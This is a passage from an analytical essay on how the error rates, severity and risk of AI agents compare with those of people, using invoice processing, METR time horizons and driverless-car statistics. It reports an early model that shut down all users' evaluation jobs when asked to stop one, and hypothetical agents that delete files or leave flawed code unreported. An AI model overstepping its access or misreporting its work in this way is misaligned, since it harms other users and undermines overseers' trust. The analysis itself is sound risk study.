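Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as t increases. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. It measures how difficult a task the agent can do, rather than how long the agent works, since the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person.

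*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's figures for November 2026, when public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That was up from about an hour in March 2025, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR had tested. The machine's error curve is therefore shifting quickly toward harder tasks, while the human curve stays roughly where it was.

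The human times behind these figures are uncertain. METR says its professionals knew much less about each task than an employee would know about a familiar project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons under other assumptions. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10%. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, but a firm needs the horizon itself to estimate the probability of error in next month's work.

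The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore adds much less difficulty for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

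METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they come with clear instructions and a program can usually check the result. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that agents struggled when feedback was unclear or they had to seek out information. The newest models still struggle with some of this work. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated that, at 80% success, horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own internal work. The factor of 33 is rough, because the estimate infers the horizons from other benchmark scores and comes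 from a critic of such forecasts. Even so, an agent will probably fail more often on a firm's own untidy tasks than on METR's tasks of the same length.

### Half-lives

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for METR's data. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a human would take. Its success rate therefore falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. This is the (1 − ε)^n model with minutes in place of steps. Ord thought that his curve fitted about as well as METR's, and he took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed and that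 agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

If the failure rate is constant, an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be about a third of its 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32). In METR's original paper, 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% horizons, so agents did worse on shorter tasks than a constant failure rate would predict.

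Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to the data:

probability of success = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the failure rate appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6.

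The choice of curve matters a lot when errors must be rare. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the half-life model puts the 99% horizon at about 23 minutes. With k = 0.6, it is less than a minute and a half. METR's own curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that it gives 99% horizons about twenty times longer. He calls these horizons "deeply uncertain", and METR doesn't publish them because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The invoice company therefore can't tell from a published 50% horizon whether a machine will err on 1% of its invoices or on 0.1%.

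### Whether human success falls more slowly

On METR's tasks, human success falls more slowly with task length than AI success. Ord noticed that people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still succeeded more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. He wrote that his half-life model, which assumes a constant failure rate, would have given 6.25% at 12 hours, but that figure comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles. Under his model, each doubling squares the success rate, which gives about 0.4%, so people beat the model by far more than he said.

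Hamilton estimated that k is about 0.37 for people. Suppose a person and an AI agent have the same 50% horizon, meaning the task length at which each succeeds half the time. On tasks an eighth as long, the formula gives the agent an 82% chance of success and the person 73%. On tasks eight times as long, it gives the agent 9% and the person 22%.

METR's human data combine people of different ability, as Ord pointed out. The weaker ones fail early, so the success rate on long tasks mainly reflects the stronger ones and declines slowly even if each person has a constant failure rate. The slow decline therefore may not mean that people are better at catching their own mistakes during long tasks, which Ord also suggested. ErnestScribbler raises a related possibility, which the public data can't rule out, that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks.

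The same problem affects the AI curve, because tasks differ from one another, as people do. In the earlier example, half of the tasks had an error rate of 0.002 a step and half had none. About 9% of all tasks fail in the first 100 steps. Of those that survive 1,000 steps, only about 2% fail in the next 100, because most of the hard ones have already failed. The failure rate seems to fall, though no task gets easier as it goes on. Zhao proves more generally that a curve with k below 1 is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

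Repeated attempts at the same task help to separate these explanations. If each task has its own constant failure rate, an agent is as likely to succeed on all four of four attempts at a task as on one attempt at a task four times as long. If long tasks are also no harder per minute than short ones, the 50% horizon for succeeding on all four attempts should be a quarter of the ordinary one. Zhao cites estimates from METR's data that it is only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Within this model, that means the failure rate rises during a task, contrary to Ord's revised view. But the inference also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a whole one-hour task, and Zhao found in experiments that longer tasks can make the same first steps harder.

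A firm can use the curve to predict how often an agent will fail on eight-hour tasks without settling this dispute, but the cause matters when the firm is considering a remedy. If length makes each step harder, splitting a long task into short ones should help. If some tasks are too hard for the agent, splitting them may not help, and the firm should give them to someone else.

There is good evidence that many failures are repeatable in this way. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm can learn to predict failures that recur on the same tasks, so it can divide the work accordingly.

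### Dividing easy and hard cases

Suppose that the invoice company sorts its invoices into easy ones, which match a purchase order from a known supplier, and hard ones, with unfamiliar suppliers or disputed amounts. On easy invoices the human errs 1% of the time and the machine 0.2%. On hard ones the human errs 3% of the time and the machine 10%. If s is the share of hard invoices, the overall error rates are

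human: 1% + 2% × s

machine: 0.2% + 9.8% × s

The machine and the human have equal error rates when s, the share of hard invoices, is 0.8/7.8, or about 10%. The machine has the lower error rate only when the share is below that.

The operator that errs less in a trial may therefore err more on a different mix of cases. If 5% of the invoices in the trial are hard, the machine errs on 0.69% of all invoices and the human on 1.1%. If the company then takes on many new suppliers and the share of hard invoices rises to 20%, the machine errs on 2.16% and the human on 1.4%, even though neither has become worse at any kind of invoice. The same thing happens when a driverless-car company expands to a city with more difficult roads, or when a firm gives a more capable system harder work.

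When 10% of the invoices are hard, the human and the machine have nearly the same error rate, 1.2% and 1.18%. But if the machine takes the easy invoices and the human takes the hard ones, the error rate falls to 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.48%. This would remove about three-fifths of the company's errors without improving either operator.

This assumes perfect sorting. If the company wrongly sends a fraction f of the easy invoices to the human and a fraction m of the hard ones to the machine, the error rate becomes

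0.48% + 0.72% × f + 0.70% × m

With f = 10% and m = 30%, the combined error rate is 0.76%, still well below the rate for either operator alone. Almost any sorting that does better than chance reduces errors. An invoice that looks routine to a person may be hard for the machine, so the company should base the categories on the machine's record of errors.

The split also changes the human's job. The human's measured error rate will be higher, 3% instead of 1.2%, like that of a refund clerk who gets all the difficult requests. The rate might fall if the human has more time for each invoice, since time pressure is among the largest multipliers in SPAR-H. It might also rise, because a person who no longer sees ordinary invoices may become worse at recognizing unusual ones.

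### Adding severity

Errors on hard cases also often cost more. Suppose an error costs $1,000 on an easy invoice and $5,000 on a hard one, whether the AI system or the human operator makes it.

| With 10% hard invoices | Human alone | Machine alone | Machine on easy, human on hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1.20% | 1.18% | 0.48% |
| Expected loss per invoice | $24.00 | $51.80 | $16.80 |

The two operators make errors almost equally often, but the machine's expected loss is more than twice the human's because its errors fall mostly on the expensive invoices. The machine now has the lower expected loss only if fewer than about 2.2% of the invoices are hard. The break-even severity ratio also differs between easy and hard invoices. On easy invoices, the machine keeps its advantage even if its errors cost up to five times as much as the human's, but on hard invoices it has an advantage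 only if its errors cost less than a third as much.

With these costs, sending a hard invoice to the machine is a much worse mistake than sending an easy one to the human. The first adds (10% − 3%) × $5,000 = $350 to the expected loss, while the second adds only (1% − 0.2%) × $1,000 = $8. When the operating costs from the previous section are included ($15 for the human and $0.50 for the machine), the company should send an invoice to the human whenever there is more than about a 6% chance that it is hard. Most of the invoices that reach the human may then turn out to be easy, but this does not prove that the sorting is wasteful.

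A company could instead have the human and the machine work on every case together. Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, simulated people alone, machines alone and the two together on tasks of low, medium and high difficulty, with a penalty for poor performance. On difficult tasks, the combination did best only if collaboration raised the pair's performance above the average of its members. Otherwise it could do worse than either alone. The simulation assumes these relationships rather than measuring them. It also generally makes the combination more expensive, since the firm pays for both operators. Sorting is attractive because each invoice needs only one operator, so the company doesn't pay twice for the easy ones.

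### How small errors spread

Harder environments can also raise severity by letting one error set off others. The sociologist Charles Perrow described two properties that cause this in *Normal Accidents* (1984). A system has *interactive complexity* when its parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators can't easily see. It has *tight coupling* when events follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to step in. Knight Capital's order router had both, because forgotten code responded to new orders and the trades went out too quickly for staff to find the cause in time.

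A simple model shows how much coupling matters. If each error triggers r further errors on average, and each of those does the same, the expected total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. With r = 0.5, one mistake leads to two errors in all. With r = 0.8 it leads to five, and with r = 0.9 to ten. If r is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit until someone intervenes or the errors run out of things to affect. The operator's own error probability is the same in each case, so a test of the operator in isolation would miss the difference.

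Interactive complexity also creates hidden common causes of failure, such as the fire that could disable all three safety valves in one hall. By Wen's values, a control loop and the operator's response to its alarm should fail together one time in 1,000. If one faulty sensor can both give the loop a wrong reading and keep the alarm from sounding, the figure is closer to one in 100. Automation can also counteract the person meant to correct it. Wen cites the Boeing 737 Max accidents, in which the flight software kept following its fixed program regardless of the pilots' corrections.

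A machine tends to tighten the coupling because it passes on its results immediately. If a clerk approves a false invoice in the afternoon and the payment leaves the next morning, a colleague has the night to notice the mistake. An agent connected directly to the bank removes that delay, and a second agent that reorders stock from the same records may act on the mistake within seconds. The company could restore the delay by holding payments overnight, but it would lose some of the early-payment discounts that made the faster machine attractive.

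## Why the more competent operator can be the riskier one

A company that replaces its invoice machine with a better one will usually lose less money to errors. It can lose more if the better machine makes costlier mistakes or if the company trusts it with larger payments. Competence is a success rate on a stated task. Risk is the expected loss from the work an operator actually does, so estimating it also requires knowing what the errors cost and what work the company assigns.

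To show how much the cost of each failure matters, Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-managing agents that each succeed on 80% of their tasks. One fails harmlessly, for example by misnaming a folder, which takes someone a few seconds to fix. The other twice deletes documents permanently from a shared drive and once overwrites a configuration file that engineers need hours to rebuild. Suppose each agent does 100 tasks, and a harmless failure costs $1, each deletion $2,000 and the lost configuration $600. The harmless agent's 20 failures then cost $20, while the destructive agent's 20 cost $4,617, even though 17 of them were just as harmless.

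If developers then eliminate those 17 harmless failures, the destructive agent's success rate rises to 97%, but its failures still cost $4,600. It is now much more competent than the harmless agent and 230 times as risky.

However, the destructive agent is slightly safer than its own earlier version. A new system is riskier than its predecessor on the same task only if its new errors add more expected loss than it removes by avoiding old ones. This can happen, for example when an agent becomes able to operate a database and therefore to delete it, but the evidence suggests that it is not the usual result. In the airline tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the newest models broke the fewest rules. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7 and was less likely to leave flawed code unreported.

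### How competence changes the work

Firms rarely keep the work fixed when they get a better system. With exposure, error probability and severity all free to change, expected loss falls only if

old error probability / new error probability > (new exposure / old exposure) × (new severity / old severity)

Severity here is the average harm per error. An error that someone catches in time counts as zero harm, so lighter checking raises severity. If the error probability halves, severity triples and the number of decisions stays the same, expected loss rises by half (1/2 × 3 = 1.5). For expected loss to stay the same, the error probability would have had to fall to a third of its old value.

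The table follows the invoice company as it gives a better machine a more demanding job. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| | Invoices a year | Error rate | Errors nobody catches | Cost of an uncaught error | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine | 10,000 | 1% | 50% | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Better machine, same work | 10,000 | 0.25% | 50% | $1,000 | $12,500 |
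| Harder invoices | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50% | $1,000 | $25,000 |
| Larger payments | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50% | $3,000 | $75,000 |
| More invoices | 20,000 | 0.5% | 50% | $3,000 | $150,000 |
| Less checking | 20,000 | 0.5% | 80% | $3,000 | $240,000 |

On the old work, the better machine cuts the loss by three-quarters. Once it handles harder invoices and larger payments, it errs half as often as the old machine did, but its errors cost three times as much, so the loss is 1.5 times what it was at the start. In the last row, the loss is almost five times what it was at the start.

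The old machine would have done even worse on the new work, losing $960,000 a year if it still made four times as many errors. The better machine is therefore riskier only because its job is riskier, and the company could keep the whole $37,500 saving by leaving the job unchanged. Whether it should depends on what the extra work is worth and who would otherwise do it. But a company that doubles its payment limit each time the error rate halves will never reduce its expected loss per invoice.

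Anthropic applied similar reasoning to Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to a small group of customers in April 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described the model as the company's best-aligned so far, meaning roughly that it came closest to behaving as its developers intended. The report still rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", because the model was more capable and people used it more autonomously. Anthropic estimates this risk from the chance that a model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Greater skill can raise the risk even when better alignment makes attempts rarer, because each attempt is more likely to get past the safeguards.

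The company explained the result with an analogy, which the Institute for Security and Technology quotes in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A careful, seasoned mountaineering guide may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice, because the skilled guide leads them on harder climbs. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes a case in which a researcher asked an early version of the model to stop one evaluation job on a server. The model took down all similar jobs for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful. It could not have disrupted anyone else's work if it had only had access to the researcher's jobs.

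Anthropic reached a similar verdict on a smaller model in June 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than for earlier models of its class. These ratings are a developer's judgments about its own products. The April assessment also leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse, so it doesn't measure the kind of loss in the table. But it shows that a developer can expect both better behaviour and higher risk from the same model.

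There is some direct evidence that people check an AI system less as they get used to it. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, its agent for writing software, new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%, according to a summary posted by CFA UK, an association of investment professionals. The longest sessions also grew longer, but smoothly across model releases, which suggests that greater capability was not the only cause. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. They may have replaced routine approval with closer attention to moments that looked wrong.

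Routine approval may have caught few errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and the company suspects that many approve by reflex. However, Anthropic was arguing for a product that asks less often, and most of the requests were probably for safe commands that deserved approval. If the old checks did catch few errors, the table's last row could overstate the harm from less checking.

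### Average accuracy and rare disasters

In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Alyssa Vance (2022) argued that researchers overestimated machines because they measured average performance, when many jobs depend on avoiding the worst outcomes. Vance reasoned that American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles and make about 100 decisions a mile, so only one decision in 10 billion is fatal. The best comparable figure she gave for a language model was 99.997% reliability, from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. That is three failures in 100,000, about 300,000 times the drivers' rate.

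Vance called her numbers "only rough Fermi estimates", meaning order-of-magnitude guesses. But their main problem is that the drivers' figure counts deaths, while the model's counts failures of any kind. If a driver made a mistake in one decision in 1,000, and one in 10 million of those mistakes killed someone, that driver would also have one fatal decision in 10 billion. By the standard applied to the model, the same driver would be 99.9% reliable and would fail about 33 times as often as the model. The figure of 100 decisions a mile is also arbitrary, and changing it would change the drivers' apparent reliability without changing how many people die.

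Several people who replied to Vance said that most driving mistakes are easy to correct with the next decision. One recalled, without giving a source, that pilots make an error about every six minutes but have time to notice and fix it. Others credited the engineers who design roads and vehicles. Surgery used to be much deadlier, and better tools and procedures did a lot to make it safer. People have also shaped jobs around their own weaknesses. According to one reply, drivers in tests steered more precisely with joysticks than with steering wheels but crashed more, because it was easier to give an extreme input by accident.

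These replies weaken the claim that humans are inherently reliable, but they don't show that a machine could safely take over the same job. Another person answered that if AI systems can't use the procedures that keep surgeons' patients safe, the surgeons are still the better choice. Expected loss depends on the harm that occurs with the existing safeguards in place. Safeguards built around human mistakes may also miss mistakes that no human would make.

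Vance was right that average accuracy is a poor guide to disasters, but her field has changed since 2022. She wrote then that Google's self-driving project was still not running on a large scale after thirteen years. Companies now operate commercial driverless taxis, so we can compare harm per mile directly instead of guessing from the error rates of text models. She also recalled working on an AI system for McDonald's drive-throughs that did not let its language model generate any text. Firms now let such models talk freely with customers. But evaluations still have the weakness she identified. Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in overall reliability, a score that combines how consistent, robust and predictable an agent is.

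They also considered the objection that a sufficiently capable model will automatically be reliable. They agreed that this is true for a model that never fails, but current models are far from that on realistic tasks.

### Attempting more than one can do reliably

Greater ability also lets an operator attempt tasks at which it will often fail. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as highly capable but "not fully reliable" on many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days, and reliable on a smaller set of simpler ones. The tasks it can do only unreliably are the dangerous ones, because people see enough successes to assign them to the model, which then fails often enough to cause losses.

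This unreliable range can widen as a system improves. In METR's original results, an agent's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon. At that ratio, the unreliable range runs from 12 minutes to an hour for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, and from about 5 hours to 27 for an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The weaker agent would mostly fail at small jobs, while the stronger one could fail at a project that would take a person most of a work week.

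A similar argument applies even to a superintelligent AI, a hypothetical system far better than people at almost every intellectual task. Skill at something new comes largely from trying it and failing, because books cover only what somebody has already worked out. A system that kept attempting new things would therefore keep making mistakes, and it would make them with technologies powerful enough to kill many people by accident. Its human overseers might be unable to foresee these mistakes.

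The strength of this argument depends on how much harm such a system would cause while learning. Existing records may already contain the answers to many problems that nobody has tried to solve, and a system could rehearse its plans in simulations, where failure does little harm. But simulations are least reliable where the science is unknown, which is also where the worst mistakes would occur if the argument is right. It also matters whether a failure can be undone. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained an error, but it harmed no one and he was able to repair it. A failed experiment on a virus might cause harm that can't be reversed.

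### Knowing when to stop or ask

A less accurate operator can be safer than a more accurate one if it can identify the tasks it is likely to get wrong and refer them to someone else. Suppose machine A processes 1,000 invoices without referring any to a person and makes 10 errors at $1,000 each, so it loses $10,000. Machine B would make 20 errors by itself, but it refers the 100 invoices with its lowest confidence scores to a person, who gets them right at a cost of $15 each. If 15 of the 20 errors would have been among those 100, B costs 5 × $1,000 + 100 × $15 = $6,500. If B's confidence scores were unrelated to its accuracy, the 100 invoices would contain only 2 of the 20 errors, and B would cost 18 × $1,000 + 100 × $15 = $19,500.

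A machine should ask for help when

chance of error × cost of error > cost of asking

If each question costs $15, the machine should ask about an invoice on which an error would cost $1,000 when the chance of error is above 1.5%. For a $20,000 error, the threshold is only 0.075%. The machine therefore needs to estimate its own chance of error more precisely when the stakes are higher, since it would have to distinguish an invoice with a 1-in-1,000 chance of error from one with a 1-in-2,000 chance.

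People replying to Vance disagreed about whether machines could do this at all. One thought that existing image classifiers could become almost perfectly reliable at reading handwritten digits if they answered "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2%. Another objected that getting a neural network to do so meaningfully was still a research problem. The first pointed to methods that worked fairly well, and the second accepted that these might be enough for digits but doubted they would carry over easily to more complicated tasks.

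The mixed results of Rabanser and colleagues on stated confidence give both sides some support. A model's stated confidence can match its average success rate without helping a firm decide which answers to check. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time might state 70% confidence in every answer. The firm needs a model that is less confident when it is about to fail, and some of the newest models had become worse at this on the tests of general assistance. The researchers also asked for the agents' confidence only after the agents had finished each task, which would be too late to stop a mistaken payment.

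On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to findings that CFA UK posted. This shows that an agent can ask more when the work gets harder, but we can't say how much loss it avoids without knowing how many of the questions it didn't ask would have prevented an error.

A firm can also learn an operator's limits from repeated failures on the same tasks, but a more competent operator can fail less consistently, which makes its limits harder to learn. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of attempting the same task.

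### Whether delaying a failure makes it worse

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) present an extreme version of the idea that competence raises the stakes. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so she would probably die instead of breaking a few bones. They argue that AI safety measures may work the same way. They define a failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. If such a failure is certain, if failures are worse when AI is more powerful, and if safety measures let AI become more powerful before it first fails, then those measures do more harm than good.

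A simple model shows how delay has this effect. Suppose failures occur at a constant rate of λ a year, and the damage that a failure would do starts at D and grows continuously at a rate of g a year. The expected damage from the first failure is

D × λ / (λ − g)

as long as λ is greater than g. With λ = 0.5 and g = 0.1, it is 1.25D. A safety measure that halves λ doubles the average wait from two years to four and raises the expected damage to about 1.67D, a third more than before.

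The result depends on counting only the first failure. If the world survives each failure and the failures continue, halving their rate halves each year's expected loss. Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar objection, in which a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much larger, but it still saves 2,000 lives. They reply that AI disasters may not be independent. An early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a later one, and AI that seems safe might attract money that brings dangerous systems sooner. Both effects are plausible, but Cappelen and colleagues don't estimate their size.

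The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that failure is certain. If a safety measure reduces the chance of ever failing from 1 to q and multiplies the damage by k, it lowers the expected loss whenever q × k is less than 1, the same condition that applied to the invoice machine. If failure is certain even with the measure, q is 1 and any increase in damage raises the expected loss. But if the measure cuts the chance of failure to 40% and doubles the damage, the expected loss falls by a fifth.

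Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to think q will stay close to 1. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable they can be. Safety also requires increasing precision, while almost any powerful action can do damage. Even if AI helped safety keep pace with danger, random fluctuations would sometimes leave danger ahead.

These reasons make perfect safety unlikely, but they don't make failure certain within any particular period. A constant 1% risk a year leads to a failure eventually, but the chance of one within 50 years is only about 40%. If the risk starts at 10% a year and halves every year, the chance of ever failing is about 19%. In later work, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that humanity will survive extremely powerful AI by aligning it with human values. Svarc replies that they haven't supported their claim that such systems would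 come into destructive conflict with people.

The argument also applies only to safety measures that lead to greater power. Cappelen and colleagues exclude sterilising surgical instruments, because it doesn't make the instruments more dangerous. They also accept that handles fixed to the rock could help the climber even if they let her climb higher, because she could grab them to slow her fall. A limit on how high she may climb would avoid the problem. If the invoice company hired a reviewer who stops half of the errors, and then felt safe enough to triple the size of its payments, its expected loss would rise by half. The reviewer would then be like the climber's chalk. A fixed payment limit would keep the reviewer's benefit.

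## Estimating harm that is rare, severe or shared by many machines

In the invoice example, $2 million errors caused $20 of the machine's $21 expected loss per decision, although they occurred only once in 100,000 decisions. At 20,000 invoices a year, the company would see about 20 ordinary errors annually and soon learn what they cost, but it would wait five years, on average, for its first $2 million error. Many comparisons of people and machines have this problem. The worst outcomes are usually the rarest, so the largest term in the expected loss often has the least data.

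### What a clean record shows

Suppose the machine has approved n invoices without a catastrophic error. If each invoice has the same probability p of causing one, and the errors are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still plausible at the usual 95% level, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

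p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, a clean record of n trials rules out a rate above 3/n with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce such a record less than one time in 20. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report no complications, for any series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has cut no bile ducts in 100 operations can rule out a risk above 3%, but not a risk of 2%.

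The invoice company's machine makes ordinary errors that cost about $1 an invoice, so its expected loss is below the human's $10 only if catastrophic errors add less than $9 an invoice. At $2 million each, catastrophic errors must occur fewer than 4.5 times per million invoices. By the rule, the company would need to process about 670,000 invoices without a catastrophe to show this, which would take 33 years at its current volume.

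The rule gives an upper limit, not a best estimate, so using 3/n in an expected-loss calculation can mislead. Suppose a hospital's old procedure kills one patient in 500, and a new one has killed none of its first 300. The upper limit for the new procedure is 1%, five times the old rate. Comparing these two figures would penalise the new procedure for its short history. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution may backfire, and recommends combining the clean record with other information about the risk. Without such information, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. Two common assumptions meant to be neutral give about 1/n and 1/(2n).

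*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that multiplying several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic. If two independent safeguards have each passed 100 tests, the rule gives a 3% limit for each. But if both really failed 3% of the time, the chance that both would pass every test would be only about one in 400, a much stricter standard than the rule's one in 20.

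### Miles without a death

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared human drivers with Waymo's driverless taxis. In the areas and years studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion non-freeway miles, a rate of 0.022 per million miles. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in those areas without a human driver from 2021 to 2024 and had no fatal crashes.

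At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal involvements. The chance of seeing none is e^(−1.1), or about one in three, so this record is too short to show that the cars kill fewer people. By the rule of three, Waymo would need to drive 3/0.022, or about 136 million miles, without a fatal involvement to show that. One such crash, even one that another driver caused, would raise the requirement to about 215 million miles. Even a fleet whose true rate was a fifth of the human rate would have only a 55% chance of driving 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

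Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* used the same reasoning in 2016 to arrive at 275 million miles. It used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about half the rate in the newer study, and halving the rate doubles the miles needed. The rates differ mainly because *Driving to Safety* counted deaths, while the newer study counted involvements in fatal crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, that is one death but two involvements. Kalra and Paddock also included freeways, which usually have fewer deaths per mile. Either figure can be right, as long as the analyst counts the machine's crashes the same way as the human ones.

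Showing that machines are better by a particular amount takes far longer. For a human rate λ₀ and a machine rate λ₁, Kalra and Paddock calculate the miles needed as

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The two constants set the confidence at 95% and the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. If the machine's death rate is 20% lower, n is about 11 billion miles. If it is only 5% lower, n is 215 billion, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a 20% reduction takes 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. Researchers therefore learn about minor crashes long before deaths, and they have to judge how well the rate of minor crashes predicts the rate of deaths.

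Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate their cars' safety by test-driving them before release. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Fleets of thousands now cover such distances much faster, but they are already carrying members of the public.

### When the software changes

The rule of three also assumes that the risk stays the same throughout the count, but a software update can easily change the risk. In 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its lights were still flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the features involved had been in the software for some time, but the fault appeared only with the release of August 20, 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would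 do. Testing the earlier releases over more miles therefore could not have revealed the fault. It led to 12 citations and no collisions before Waymo replaced the software in November.

A strict analyst would restart the count with every release. If a company updated its software every 15 million miles, a clean record on each version would rule out only rates above 0.2 per million, nine times the human rate. The company could then never show that its cars were safer than people, however many miles they drove in total.

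Restarting is too strict if most of the software's behaviour carries over. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's post to a mailing list on system safety, suggests instead asking how much the driving adds to developers' existing evidence. Suppose that, from simulations and track tests, engineers see an 80% chance that a car has a fifth of the human rate of fatal involvements and a 20% chance that it has three times the human rate. At the lower rate, the car would have an 80% chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash. At the higher rate, the chance would be about 4%. Completing those miles without a fatal crash would therefore raise the engineers' confidence in the lower rate from 80% to about 99%.

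If the next update has a 5% chance of turning the safe version into the dangerous one, confidence that the system is safe drops to 94%. Most of the remaining doubt is then about the update, so the company can reduce it faster by testing the change than by driving more miles with the old version.

### Heavy tails

Rare harms are even harder to estimate when their size varies widely. A distribution of losses has a *heavy tail* when very large losses are common enough that a single one can rival the sum of all the others. For example, suppose every error costs at least $1,000, and the chance that it costs more than x thousand dollars is

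x^(−1.2)

The average loss is $6,000, but half of all losses are below $1,800. The largest 1% account for 46% of the expected loss.

A company that has recorded 100 errors has a 37% chance of having seen none from this top 1%. Its average recorded loss will then be about $3,250, a little over half the true figure. Losses in the top 1% average about $280,000, so a single one would add about $2,800 to the average of the 100.

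The worst loss so far is also a poor guide to how large later losses could be. With this distribution, the first loss to exceed the record will be, on average, six times as large as the old record. If the exponent were −1 instead of −1.2, the average would be infinite, and the expected loss would depend entirely on whatever limits the losses, such as the firm's bankruptcy. A firm can also set its own limit. Capping each loss at $50,000 would lower the average from $6,000 to about $3,700 and make it easier to estimate, since no single event could change it much.

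*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) calls expected performance "a weak guide" in high-stakes work because rare conditions can account for most of the harm to society. The average a firm measures in ordinary operation often leaves out those conditions.

When a machine is too new to have a useful loss record, an analyst can borrow one. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, starts from the record of a similar process, such as older warehouse robots, and adds a small chance of an extreme failure. In his example, people take 10 time units on average to pick an order, while an AI system normally takes 8 but has a 2% chance of failing badly. The AI system loses its advantage when

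0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × average delay after a failure > 10

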